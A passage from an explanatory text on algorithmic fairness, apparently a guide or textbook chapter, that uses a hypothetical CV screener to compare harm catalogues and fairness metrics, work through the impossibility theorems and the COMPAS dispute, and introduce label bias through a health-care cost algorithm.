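| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups that differ in relevant ways | A career break predicts performance in A but not in B |
| Learning bias | Choices made in training widen a gap | The vendor shrinks the model to save money, and it gets worse at reading unusual CVs |
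| Evaluation bias | The test data or metrics don't suit the real use | The vendor tests on CVs from another country |
| Deployment bias | People use the system in ways it was not built for | Recruiters treat a pass mark as a ranking |

Representation bias is easy to confuse with representational harm, but either can occur without the other. Representation bias is a shortage of data about a group, while representational harm means insulting the group or erasing it.

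A team that lists a cause, such as "unrepresentative data", alongside a harm, such as "wrongful rejection", is likely to test for the first and believe it has dealt with the second. Counting the CVs from group B shows whether the data include enough of them, but not whether any qualified person in B was denied an interview. The list of harms determines what to test, and a separate list of causes helps explain why a test failed.

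### Catalogues from papers and catalogues from incidents

The largest catalogue of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted its entries from other people's frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). It listed about 770 risks in August 2024 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025) and 1,725 in the version of March 2026. Slattery and colleagues classify each risk in two ways. The first scheme records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after release. The second sorts risks by their effects into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

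This separation is right, but the second scheme does not keep to it. "Governance failure" and "lack of transparency" are conditions that allow harm rather than harms that people suffer directly. The subdomain most relevant to bias, "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", combines allocative and representational harm in one entry. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents that dealt with a single category of risk, giving as an example a document solely about types of unfair decision-making. A developer worried about discrimination will therefore find less detail in the repository than its size suggests.

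Incident databases record events instead of possibilities. The AI Incident Database collects reports of "alleged" harms and near misses, so an entry does not prove that anyone suffered harm. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) gathers cases that the media have covered. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions behind such collections. The OECD counts only harm that has happened. If the vendor released a discriminatory update and withdrew it before any employer used it, the AI Incident Database could list the case, but the OECD's definition would exclude it.

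The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by harm, and another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, sorts them by technical cause. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a search by category will miss cases. AIAAIC has its own list of harms, described in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). The team developed it with more than 25 volunteers because they found existing lists narrow, unclear and aimed at specialists.

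| Catalogue | What it lists | Size | How people compiled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Harms | 5 types, 20 sub-types | Review of 172 articles and frameworks, up to July 2022 |
| Suresh and Guttag | Causes | 7 sources | Analysis of each stage of development |
| Slattery and colleagues (MIT) | Causes and effects, separately | 1,725 risks | Extraction from 74 documents |
| AI Incident Database | Events | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 | Contributors submit news reports and editors review them |
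| AIAAIC Repository | Events, with a list of harms | More than 2,200 incidents; 9 categories of harm, 69 sub-categories | Media coverage; volunteers drew the categories from about 1,500 cases |

The AI Incident Database count comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the AIAAIC count comes from *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

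For a product like the screener, Shelby and colleagues' list is the best place to start, because its entries describe what happens to people. The incident databases are more useful afterwards, for checking whether similar products have caused harms the team missed.

### From an entry to a test

An entry such as "opportunity loss" is too general to test. The developer has to name who would suffer the harm, state an observable result, rate its severity, and then assign a test or record that none exists.

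Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, does part of this for software built on large language models. Zhou pairs each of six categories of risk with a kind of test, such as questions with known answers for factual errors, leakage tests for privacy, and "bias probes" for unfairness. Every category therefore has a test, but the term "bias probe" doesn't specify which groups to compare or what difference would count as bias. Zhou's example of an assistant that words messages to patients differently for different groups is closer to something a tester could use.

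Testers also have to judge how severe each harm is, because the catalogues seldom include severity ratings. Slattery and colleagues did not rate how likely or serious their risks are, although the MIT AI Risk Repository website has a separate tool that sorts past incidents by severity and number of people affected. For a screener, the rating can depend on how much one person loses, how many people lose it, and whether anyone can put it right.

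Three harms of the CV screener show how this works. For the second, suppose the vendor has added a language model that writes a two-line summary of each CV that reaches a recruiter.

| Step | Wrongful rejection | Stereotyped summaries | Rejection by every employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Opportunity loss (allocative) | Stereotyping (representational) | No exact match; opportunity loss is nearest |
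| Who is affected | Qualified applicants in B | Applicants in B whose CVs reach a recruiter | Qualified people in either group who apply to several of the vendor's clients |
| Observable result | The screener rejects qualified applicants from B at a rate more than 5 points above that for A | The same CV gets fewer mentions of leadership under a surname common in B | All the clients reject the same qualified person more often than they would with unrelated screeners |
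| Severity | High: the applicant loses a chance of a job and seldom learns why | Medium: the recruiter can still read the CV, but may not | High for each person; nobody knows how many |
| Test | Equivalence test on applicants whose qualifications somebody has checked | Paired test of the summaries | None that one employer can run |

For the second column, the record should note that a paired test can show that the wording differs, but not whether applicants would find it demeaning. Somebody has to show applicants the summaries and ask them. General benchmarks for stereotypes are no substitute, because they don't contain this employer's applicants or this vendor's summaries.

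### A harm that group metrics miss

The third harm can occur when there is no gap between groups at all. Suppose five employers with similar clerical jobs all use version 3 with the same settings. It wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in both A and B. If the employers used five unrelated screeners with the same error rate, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that a qualified person would lose all five opportunities would be

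0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000.

With the shared screener it is 1 in 5, because the same CV gets the same answer each time. Each employer's error rates are the same in both situations, and the gap between A and B is zero in both, so an auditor who examined all five employers one at a time would find no difference.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenisation and uses CV screening to explain it. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that such exclusion is unfair even when a system is accurate overall. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found more across-the-board rejection by one vendor's clients than chance would predict.

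*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that if each firm hires the best candidate still available, a shared ranking does not shut out everyone the first firm passes over, because the people ranked above them take jobs and leave the pool. The same number of people end up without work as under separate rankings, though probably not the same people. This is a good reason not to blame shared software for unemployment in general. The objection applies less to a screener with a fixed pass mark, which rejects a CV however many better candidates have already found jobs. Sharing software also matters a great deal to anyone it misreads, because every employer uses the same software.

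A single employer cannot test for this because it doesn't see what happens to its applicants elsewhere, but the vendor can test for it. Bommasani and colleagues ran stored applicant data through all of a vendor's models to find out how each person would have fared, and a CV vendor could do the same. It should compare the result with those of several unrelated screeners, not only with chance, because even unrelated systems tend to reject some of the same CVs. Until the vendor does this, the employer should record the harm as untested.

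### Comparing the lists with real incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks people worry about with those reported in the news. It draws on 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards (the documents where developers describe a model and its limits), 967 risks from an earlier version of the MIT repository, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model sorted the developers' mentions and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. People had already labeled the repository's own risks by hand.

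Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of the developers' mentions and 27% of the incidents. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents but only 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers' mentions. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of the incidents.

The database reflects what journalists notice, so these figures do not show that developers worry too much about bias. A fraud with a faked video makes a good story, while an applicant whom a screener wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it happened. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers on similar grounds, arguing that slow and diffuse harms seldom reach the news. The figures also do not show how well a catalogue predicts incidents. Testing that would mean freezing a catalogue on a given date and checking how many later incidents fitted its entries.

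Catalogues also differ in what they include. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they reviewed covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. A developer who relies on one framework can therefore expect to miss much of what the others cover.

People who use the same catalogue also classify cases differently:

- In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, a check on 150 cases found acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on what had failed.
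- In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers classified five AI security incidents. Agreement was good overall, averaging 0.71 on the index they used, but they differed most about harm, perhaps because two of them had much less background in the subject.
- *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced such differences without removing them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds.

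Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders can apply the MIT categories consistently. This matters less for a developer than for a statistician who counts incidents. Two testers may disagree about whether a clumsy summary is stereotyping or demeaning, but if they have written down the observable result, they will run the same test.

### What a completed list leaves out

Some omissions come from how the lists were compiled. Shelby and colleagues worked mainly from academic writing in English, and they acknowledge that this literature favours Western perspectives and leaves out the work of community campaigners. Their review ended before chatbots came into wide use, and none of their 20 sub-types covers one person being rejected by every employer. They also list "alienation" twice, as a representational harm and as a quality-of-service harm, so a team that counts entries may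 count one injury twice.

Other entries are too vague to test. Rao and colleagues found model cards that listed risks such as "makes mistakes" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". No test result could show that a system was free of either. A team that cannot say what it would observe if the harm occurred should rewrite the entry or mark it as untestable.

The greatest danger is that people mistake a completed list for evidence that the system is safe. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations can "demonstrate due diligence" by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. Such documentation shows that somebody considered the subject, but not that the system is safe. Shelby and colleagues are more cautious, warning against treating their taxonomy as final and worrying that any such structure can narrow its users' imagination.

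Rao and colleagues found that about 85% of the 64,116 model cards on Hugging Face with a section on risks had nothing substantive in that section, and most of those still contained the template's request for details. A reviewer who checked only that the section existed would have passed them all. For the screener, the reviewer should ask to see the test result for each entry, the harms nobody has tested, and the entries the team removed and why. Rejected applicants and recruiters should also be able to add to the list, because they may know of harms that no catalogue contains.

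## Choosing fairness metrics and seeing where they conflict

For each harm on the list, the developer needs a metric that can be compared between groups. Toolkits offer dozens. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) calculated 30 of them on seven datasets and found that the 26 metrics for classifiers fell into seven clusters of near-duplicates. Metrics from different clusters often disagreed. A developer can therefore ignore most of the metrics, but still has to choose between the clusters.

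*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts most group metrics into three categories, which compare across groups how often a system selects people, how often it makes errors about them, and what can be inferred about them from its results. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means an applicant is qualified, D = 1 means the screener selects her, G is her group, and S is her score, if the screener gives one. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the screener selects.

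### Comparing selection rates

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction. Calculating it does not require knowing who is qualified, so prejudiced records of past performance cannot distort the result. It is useful for detecting exclusion that may be built into the job requirements.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised to demographic parity, which requires selecting the same proportion of people from each group. First, a company could meet this requirement by choosing qualified people from group A and unqualified people from group B. This can happen without malice if the company has little data on group B. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base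 rates differ between the groups. It is the wrong choice where a decision should depend on a real difference in need, such as when a diabetes clinic decides whom to treat.

Conditional demographic parity compares only people who share a legitimate characteristic L, such as a required certificate:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) explains why a developer might want this form. If men and women differ in a qualification that the job requires, the resulting gap counts as unfair under plain demographic parity, and removing it may make the system less useful. The risk is in the choice of L, because comparing only applicants with equal experience would hide any past refusal to train people from B.

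### Comparing error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified people (Y = 0), so the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) must each match across groups. A perfect predictor satisfies both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

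Equal opportunity suits decisions where the main harm is refusing people something they deserved. It is too weak where wrongly approving people also causes harm. A lender might approve the same share of reliable borrowers in both groups while giving many more unaffordable loans to one of them. Equalised odds would reveal this. Both metrics are poor choices if the labels are unreliable. For example, if biased recruiters decided who counted as "qualified", equal opportunity protects only the people they gave that label.

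### Comparing what a result means

Predictive parity requires that selected people be equally likely to be qualified:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

This probability is precision, also known as positive predictive value (PPV). Equal precision gives a recruiter no statistical reason to discount candidates from one group. But precision is calculated only from the people selected. A screener that picked three outstanding applicants from group B and rejected all the others would have 100% precision for that group.

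Calibration applies to scores. Within each group, the score must equal the share of people who turn out to be qualified:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Without calibration across groups, the same score means different levels of risk for different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who treated women and men with that score alike would have been too harsh on the women.

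A system can easily be calibrated and still discriminate. In another of their examples, a bank bases its risk scores only on an applicant's postcode. Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, so the scores are calibrated, but Black applicants tend to live in areas with more defaults. The bank can then refuse nearly all Black applicants, including those whose income and credit history show that they would repay. A calibrated score can also fail predictive parity, because the people above the cut-off may be mostly just above it in one group and mostly well above it in the other.

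### Looking inside the groups

Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision about applicants x and x′, it can be written as

|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where d measures how much the two differ in ways that matter for the task. If d is 0.05, their chances of selection may differ by at most 5 percentage points. This protects people whom group averages overlook, but somebody has to supply d, and Hardt and colleagues note how hard that is. A team that regards a career break as a large difference will find that penalising carers is perfectly fair. The metric is the wrong choice unless the team can defend its measure of similarity to outsiders. Counterfactual definitions, which compare an applicant with herself as a member of another group, need a different kind of test, the paired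 test.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced in 2018, extends calibration to a large collection of overlapping subgroups:

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, x in C) − s| ≤ α, for every score s and every subgroup C in the collection

Here α is a small permitted error. The postcode bank would fail this test if the collection of groups included people with good credit histories in poor districts, because their scores would overstate their risk. Multicalibration cannot help a subgroup that the available data do not identify, or one too small to measure. It is also the wrong metric for judging a cut-off, because a multicalibrated score can still produce unequal selection and error rates.

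### Scoring the CV screener

Version 3 of the screener issues decisions and no scores, so the confusion matrix supplies most of the answers.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Demographic parity (selection rate) | 50% | 38% | Impact ratio 0.76, below four-fifths |
| Equal opportunity (TPR) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalised odds (TPR and FPR) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Passes |
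| Predictive parity (precision) | 80% | 63% | Fails by 17 points |

Since equalised odds includes equal opportunity, the screener passes one independent test and fails two. The 0.76 is 38% divided by 50%. Rejected applicants are also more likely to be qualified in A (100 of 500, or 20%) than in B (60 of 620, or about 10%). The matrix cannot show whether the screener meets conditional demographic parity, individual fairness or multicalibration, which require data on individual applicants.

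### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The vendor might hope to repair the two failures and keep the equal error rates. Simple arithmetic rules this out. Let p be a group's base rate and N the number of applicants in it. The screener selects N × p × TPR qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified ones. Among those it selects, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal gives

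[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The screener selects 140 unqualified and 240 qualified people, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is 140/240, or 0.583. Multiplying 0.429 by 0.583 and by the TPR of 0.8 gives 0.20, the false positive rate in the table. For group A, the calculation is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, which is also 0.20.

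Suppose the vendor raises precision in B to 80% and keeps the TPR at 80%. The formula then requires an FPR of 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%, so the screener may select only 60 unqualified people from B instead of 140. Error rates are no longer equal, and B's selection rate falls to 30%, which lowers the impact ratio to 0.60. Reaching 80% precision with the FPR still at 20% would require a TPR of 187%, which is impossible. If the screener instead equalizes selection rates by selecting 500 people from B, at most 60% of them can be qualified, because only 300 qualified people applied.

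Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to prove that a tool with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. The exception usually given is perfect prediction, but the formula also allows one kind of imperfect tool. A screener that never selected an unqualified person would have 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and could still miss the same share of qualified people in each.

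*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

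A short calculation shows why. Call the average score of qualified people u and that of unqualified people v. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × u + (1 − p) × v = p

must hold in both groups with the same u and v. Subtracting the equation for one group from that for the other leaves u − v = 1 whenever the base rates differ. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0.

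Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which for the screener is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. It disappears only if the two rates are the same, in which case the screener does no better than a lottery, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, generalise this into a limit that a developer can check:

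selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|

Version 3 is exactly at this limit, so its vendor can shrink the selection gap only by introducing an error gap or by making the screener worse at telling qualified people from unqualified ones. Version 4, the candidate from the search for a less discriminatory alternative, introduces an error gap. Its selection gap is 7 points and its impact ratio is 0.85, but its true positive rates differ by 8 points in B's favour.

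### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS risk scores for criminal defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it labelled Black people low risk about half as often as white people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated by race.

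Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. Both sides had described the tool correctly. It was approximately calibrated, and its precision was about the same for both groups at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones. Its error rates differed between the groups at all of these cut-offs, and the differences were still large at the higher cut-off that critics had argued for.

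The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The identity implies that, with equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual true positive rate was higher for Black defendants, which accounts for the rest of the gap. No adjustment of the cut-off could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

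This does not make the complaint empty. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence than low-risk ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between the groups is

(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

A person wrongly labelled high risk serves extra time even if the label is reliable on average. If a high score led to help with housing or addiction instead, the same error rates would have a different moral meaning. The mathematics also assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, but the data record arrests, and police may arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct.

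### One standard can produce unequal errors

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are poor measures of discrimination. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the cut-off. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

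Suppose a different screener estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified and selects everyone above 50%. Of every 100 applicants in A, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. In B, 40 have a 60% chance and 60 have a 10% chance. All the estimates are accurate. The screener selects 45 of the 50 qualified people in A, or 90%, but only 24 of the 30 in B, or 80%. Its false positive rate is 10% in A and 23% in B. It fails equalised odds even though it applies the same standard to everyone. To select 90% of the qualified people in B, it would have to select 30 more people with a 10% chance, 27 of them unqualified.

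Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same pattern in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If society's preferred cut-off for detention were a 25% risk, equalising false positive rates would require a cut-off of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts their conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.) A group's false positive rate can also fall because of a policy that harms the group. If police began arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall.

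A good reply is that a common cut-off is fair only if the risk estimates use the relevant information. The postcode bank shows how a score that looks accurate can hide discrimination by leaving information out. In the invented example, the strongest applicants in B have only a 60% chance because their CVs reveal less about them. A typing test might separate the good typists from the rest. Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds partly because it gives the developer a reason to look for such information instead of leaving the worse-measured group to bear the errors. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports the general point by proving that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less infra-marginality.

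Better data will not always close a gap in error rates between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel's model for Broward County ranked Black defendants by risk about as well as white defendants, but its false positive rates for the two groups still differed widely. The researchers could equalise those rates by degrading the predictions for Black defendants to barely better than chance. Unequal error rates are therefore a reason to investigate, but equalising them is a poor optimisation target.

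### Equality by making people worse off

Levelling down means reaching parity by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. The screener could close its 12-point gap by rejecting another 120 people from A. If it chose them at random from those it now selects, about 96 would be qualified, and the true positive rate in A would fall from 80% to 61%. Nobody in B would gain unless the employer gave the freed interviews to applicants from B.

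*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates how narrowing a gap in error rates can do harm, using the example of a lung cancer tool that misses more cases in Black patients. Its developers flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms. Once they will accept no more false alarms, they can still narrow the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This leaves more people with undetected cancer and benefits no Black patient.

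The usual method produces such results because parity limits the difference between two groups' results without setting the level of either, and the optimiser is also designed to preserve accuracy. Changing borderline cases loses the least accuracy, so the optimiser raises the worse-off group partway and lowers the better-off group to meet it. Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced this with example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The worse-off group gained in those examples, so they are not cases of parity that helps nobody, but a report giving only the gap would still conceal the better-off group's losses.

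To comply with a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers adverts so that different groups would see them more evenly. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the change with real adverts and found that it reduced the differences measured under the settlement but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found a stronger form of this harm in experiments with adjusted cut-offs, where the fairness metric improved but every subgroup lost by a similar amount.

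Some losses to the better-off group are defensible. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, one more for B means one fewer for A. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not object to losses like this that benefit another group. For losses that help no one, their remedy is a minimum rate for every group. For the screener, this could mean finding at least 80% of qualified applicants in both A and B. If a developer reports both rates as well as the gap between them, readers can see levelling down.

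### Failures at the intersections of traits

A system can pass for each trait separately and fail for a combination. Suppose the employer divides its qualified applicants by sex as well as by group and finds these results:

| Qualified applicants selected | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 190 of 250 (76%) | 210 of 250 (84%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Group B | 130 of 150 (87%) | 110 of 150 (73%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
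| Both | 320 of 400 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |

There is no overall gap between A and B or between men and women. But a qualified woman in B has a 73% chance, compared with 87% for a qualified man in B. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. The employer can find it only by calculating the rates in the four inner cells.

Dividing people more finely also worsens the conflict between metrics. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) proves that the largest difference in base rates among combined groups is at least as big as the difference between the original groups. If 30% of B is qualified overall, the rate might be 35% for men and 25% for women, which puts the women's rate further from A's. Ferrara finds that standard metrics often flag gaps that are only noise in small intersectional groups, while rigid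 thresholds miss real gaps in large ones. The employer therefore needs enough applicants in each group before it draws conclusions.

### How far the conflict matters in practice

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which is stricter than practice requires. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that approximate versions of their three conditions require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but their theorem does not show how unequal the base rates or how imperfect the prediction can be at a given tolerance.

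Bell and colleagues worked this out by computer for false positive rates, false negative rates and precision. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations that satisfied all three when base rates differed by less than 20 points. The screener is at the edge of that range. If its results for A stay as they are, and B's error rates may each differ by 5 points, precision in B can reach only 71%, 4 points below the 75% that the tolerance requires. A more selective version could keep all three gaps within 5 points. With a TPR of 80% in both groups and an FPR of 10% in A and 5% in B, precision would be 89% in A and 87% in B. But this version would select 45% of A and 27.5% of B, an impact ratio of 0.61, so this compromise between the three metrics would make demographic parity worse.

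Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in five real datasets. For employment in New York, where 44% of women and 49% of men were employed, a solution existed whatever share of people the system selected. They found none for an outcome in a Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, although the difference was only about 6 points. The identity helps explain this because it depends on the ratio of p/(1 − p) in the two groups, which is 1.2 for employment and 2.7 for the exam.

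Their search used the true outcomes to choose people, so it shows that a satisfactory selection exists but not that anyone could train a model to find it. Evidence from working methods is more mixed. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports that classifiers that keep predictive parity and come as close as possible to equal error rates often perform nearly as well as the solution with the lowest loss (total penalty for errors). In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard correction, which sets different cut-offs for different groups, to eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending and health. The correction reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases with a large initial gap and increased it in 3 of 4 that were already nearly fair. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla excluded very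 small groups or fitted the cut-offs on separate data, which suggests that measurement caused much of the trouble. Four nearly fair cases are too few to support a general rule, but they are a reason not to apply a correction by default.

Passing several metrics would not show that a system is free of unjust bias either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that for any finite checklist, if two groups' data differ at all, some further criterion detects the difference. They treat every such difference, even one in favourite hobbies, as potential unfairness, which is a much broader category than unjust bias. The theorem is a reason to distrust certificates based on passing many metrics, and a developer still has to say which differences matter.

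### A procedure for choosing

European rules may soon require developers to explain that choice. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that prEN 18283, a draft standard supporting the Act, would require providers to justify their choice of metric for each risk and fix their tolerances before testing. According to the draft, no system can optimise all the metrics at once. The draft leaves the choice to providers, who therefore need a method for making it.

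To choose a fairness metric, a developer should first identify whom each type of error harms. A wrongly rejected applicant loses a possible job, while the employer bears most of the cost of interviewing someone unqualified. In a detention decision, a false positive deprives a defendant of his freedom, and a false negative may endanger a victim. The main metric should compare groups among the people who would suffer the more serious harm, and the developer should ask them, or people like them, whether it has judged the harm correctly.

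| Situation | Starting point | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A wrongful rejection denies someone a job, loan or treatment | Equal opportunity | The labels repeat old prejudice |
| A false alarm leads to detention or a fraud investigation | Equal false positive rates | Risk is distributed differently in the groups |
| Both kinds of error do serious harm | Equalised odds | The only way to reach it is to level down |
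| A person reads a score before deciding | Calibration, checked in subgroups too | The score leaves out relevant information |
| Past exclusion shaped the labels or the requirements | Demographic parity | The system may select the wrong people within a group |
| A particular requirement is clearly legitimate | Conditional demographic parity | The requirement itself excludes people unjustly |

Next, the developer asks whether the labels can be trusted, because equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity, calibration and multicalibration all depend on them. If "qualified" means that a recruiter once liked a similar CV, a perfect result on all five is weak evidence that the system is fair. The developer should then find a better label or give more weight to selection rates, which can be compared without labels.

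The law may partly determine the choice of metric. In the US and Europe, a claim of disparate impact or indirect discrimination usually begins with how a practice affects a group, so an employer needs the selection rates even if it considers another metric fairer. The law also limits how a disparity can be corrected. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by applying different cut-offs to different groups, and the correction that Narla tested also uses different cut-offs. US hiring law prohibits this for race and sex, so the screener's vendor must look for better inputs or a better model.

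For version 3, equal opportunity is a reasonable main metric, provided that somebody has checked the qualifications. The employer sets a tolerance of 5 points and a floor of 80% for every group, and calculates the rates separately for men and women within A and B. Even though the error rates are equal, the impact ratio is 0.76, so the employer must still defend the job requirements and consider version 4, which passes the four-fifths rule but exceeds the 5-point tolerance in B's favour. Because precision is low in B, recruiters should assess each selected candidate on evidence from the application or an interview. The group average of 63% does not show which of the 380 people are qualified.

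## Checking the labels, the group data and who is missing

The figures for the CV screener depend on knowing for certain who was qualified. Suppose the 300 "qualified" applicants in group B are those whom the employer's past recruiters would have approved, and that the recruiters also judged 100 capable people unqualified because of career breaks. The screener learned from the recruiters and rejects all 100. According to the records, it selects 240 of 300 qualified people in B, or 80%, the same rate as in A. It actually selects 240 of 400, or 60%. The employer is about to certify the system because it calculated equal opportunity correctly from these records, but the real gap is 20 percentage points, four times its tolerance margin.

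Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded outcome that affects some groups more than others. No metric calculated from the same records can reveal it. Wrong data on group membership and an unsuitable test sample can mislead in the same way, so a developer has to check all three before calculating any metrics.

### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The program scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, excluding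 race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers had the program's inputs, scores and training label, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Outsiders rarely get all of these. They checked whether the same score meant the same thing for both races, first for medical costs and then for health:

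| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

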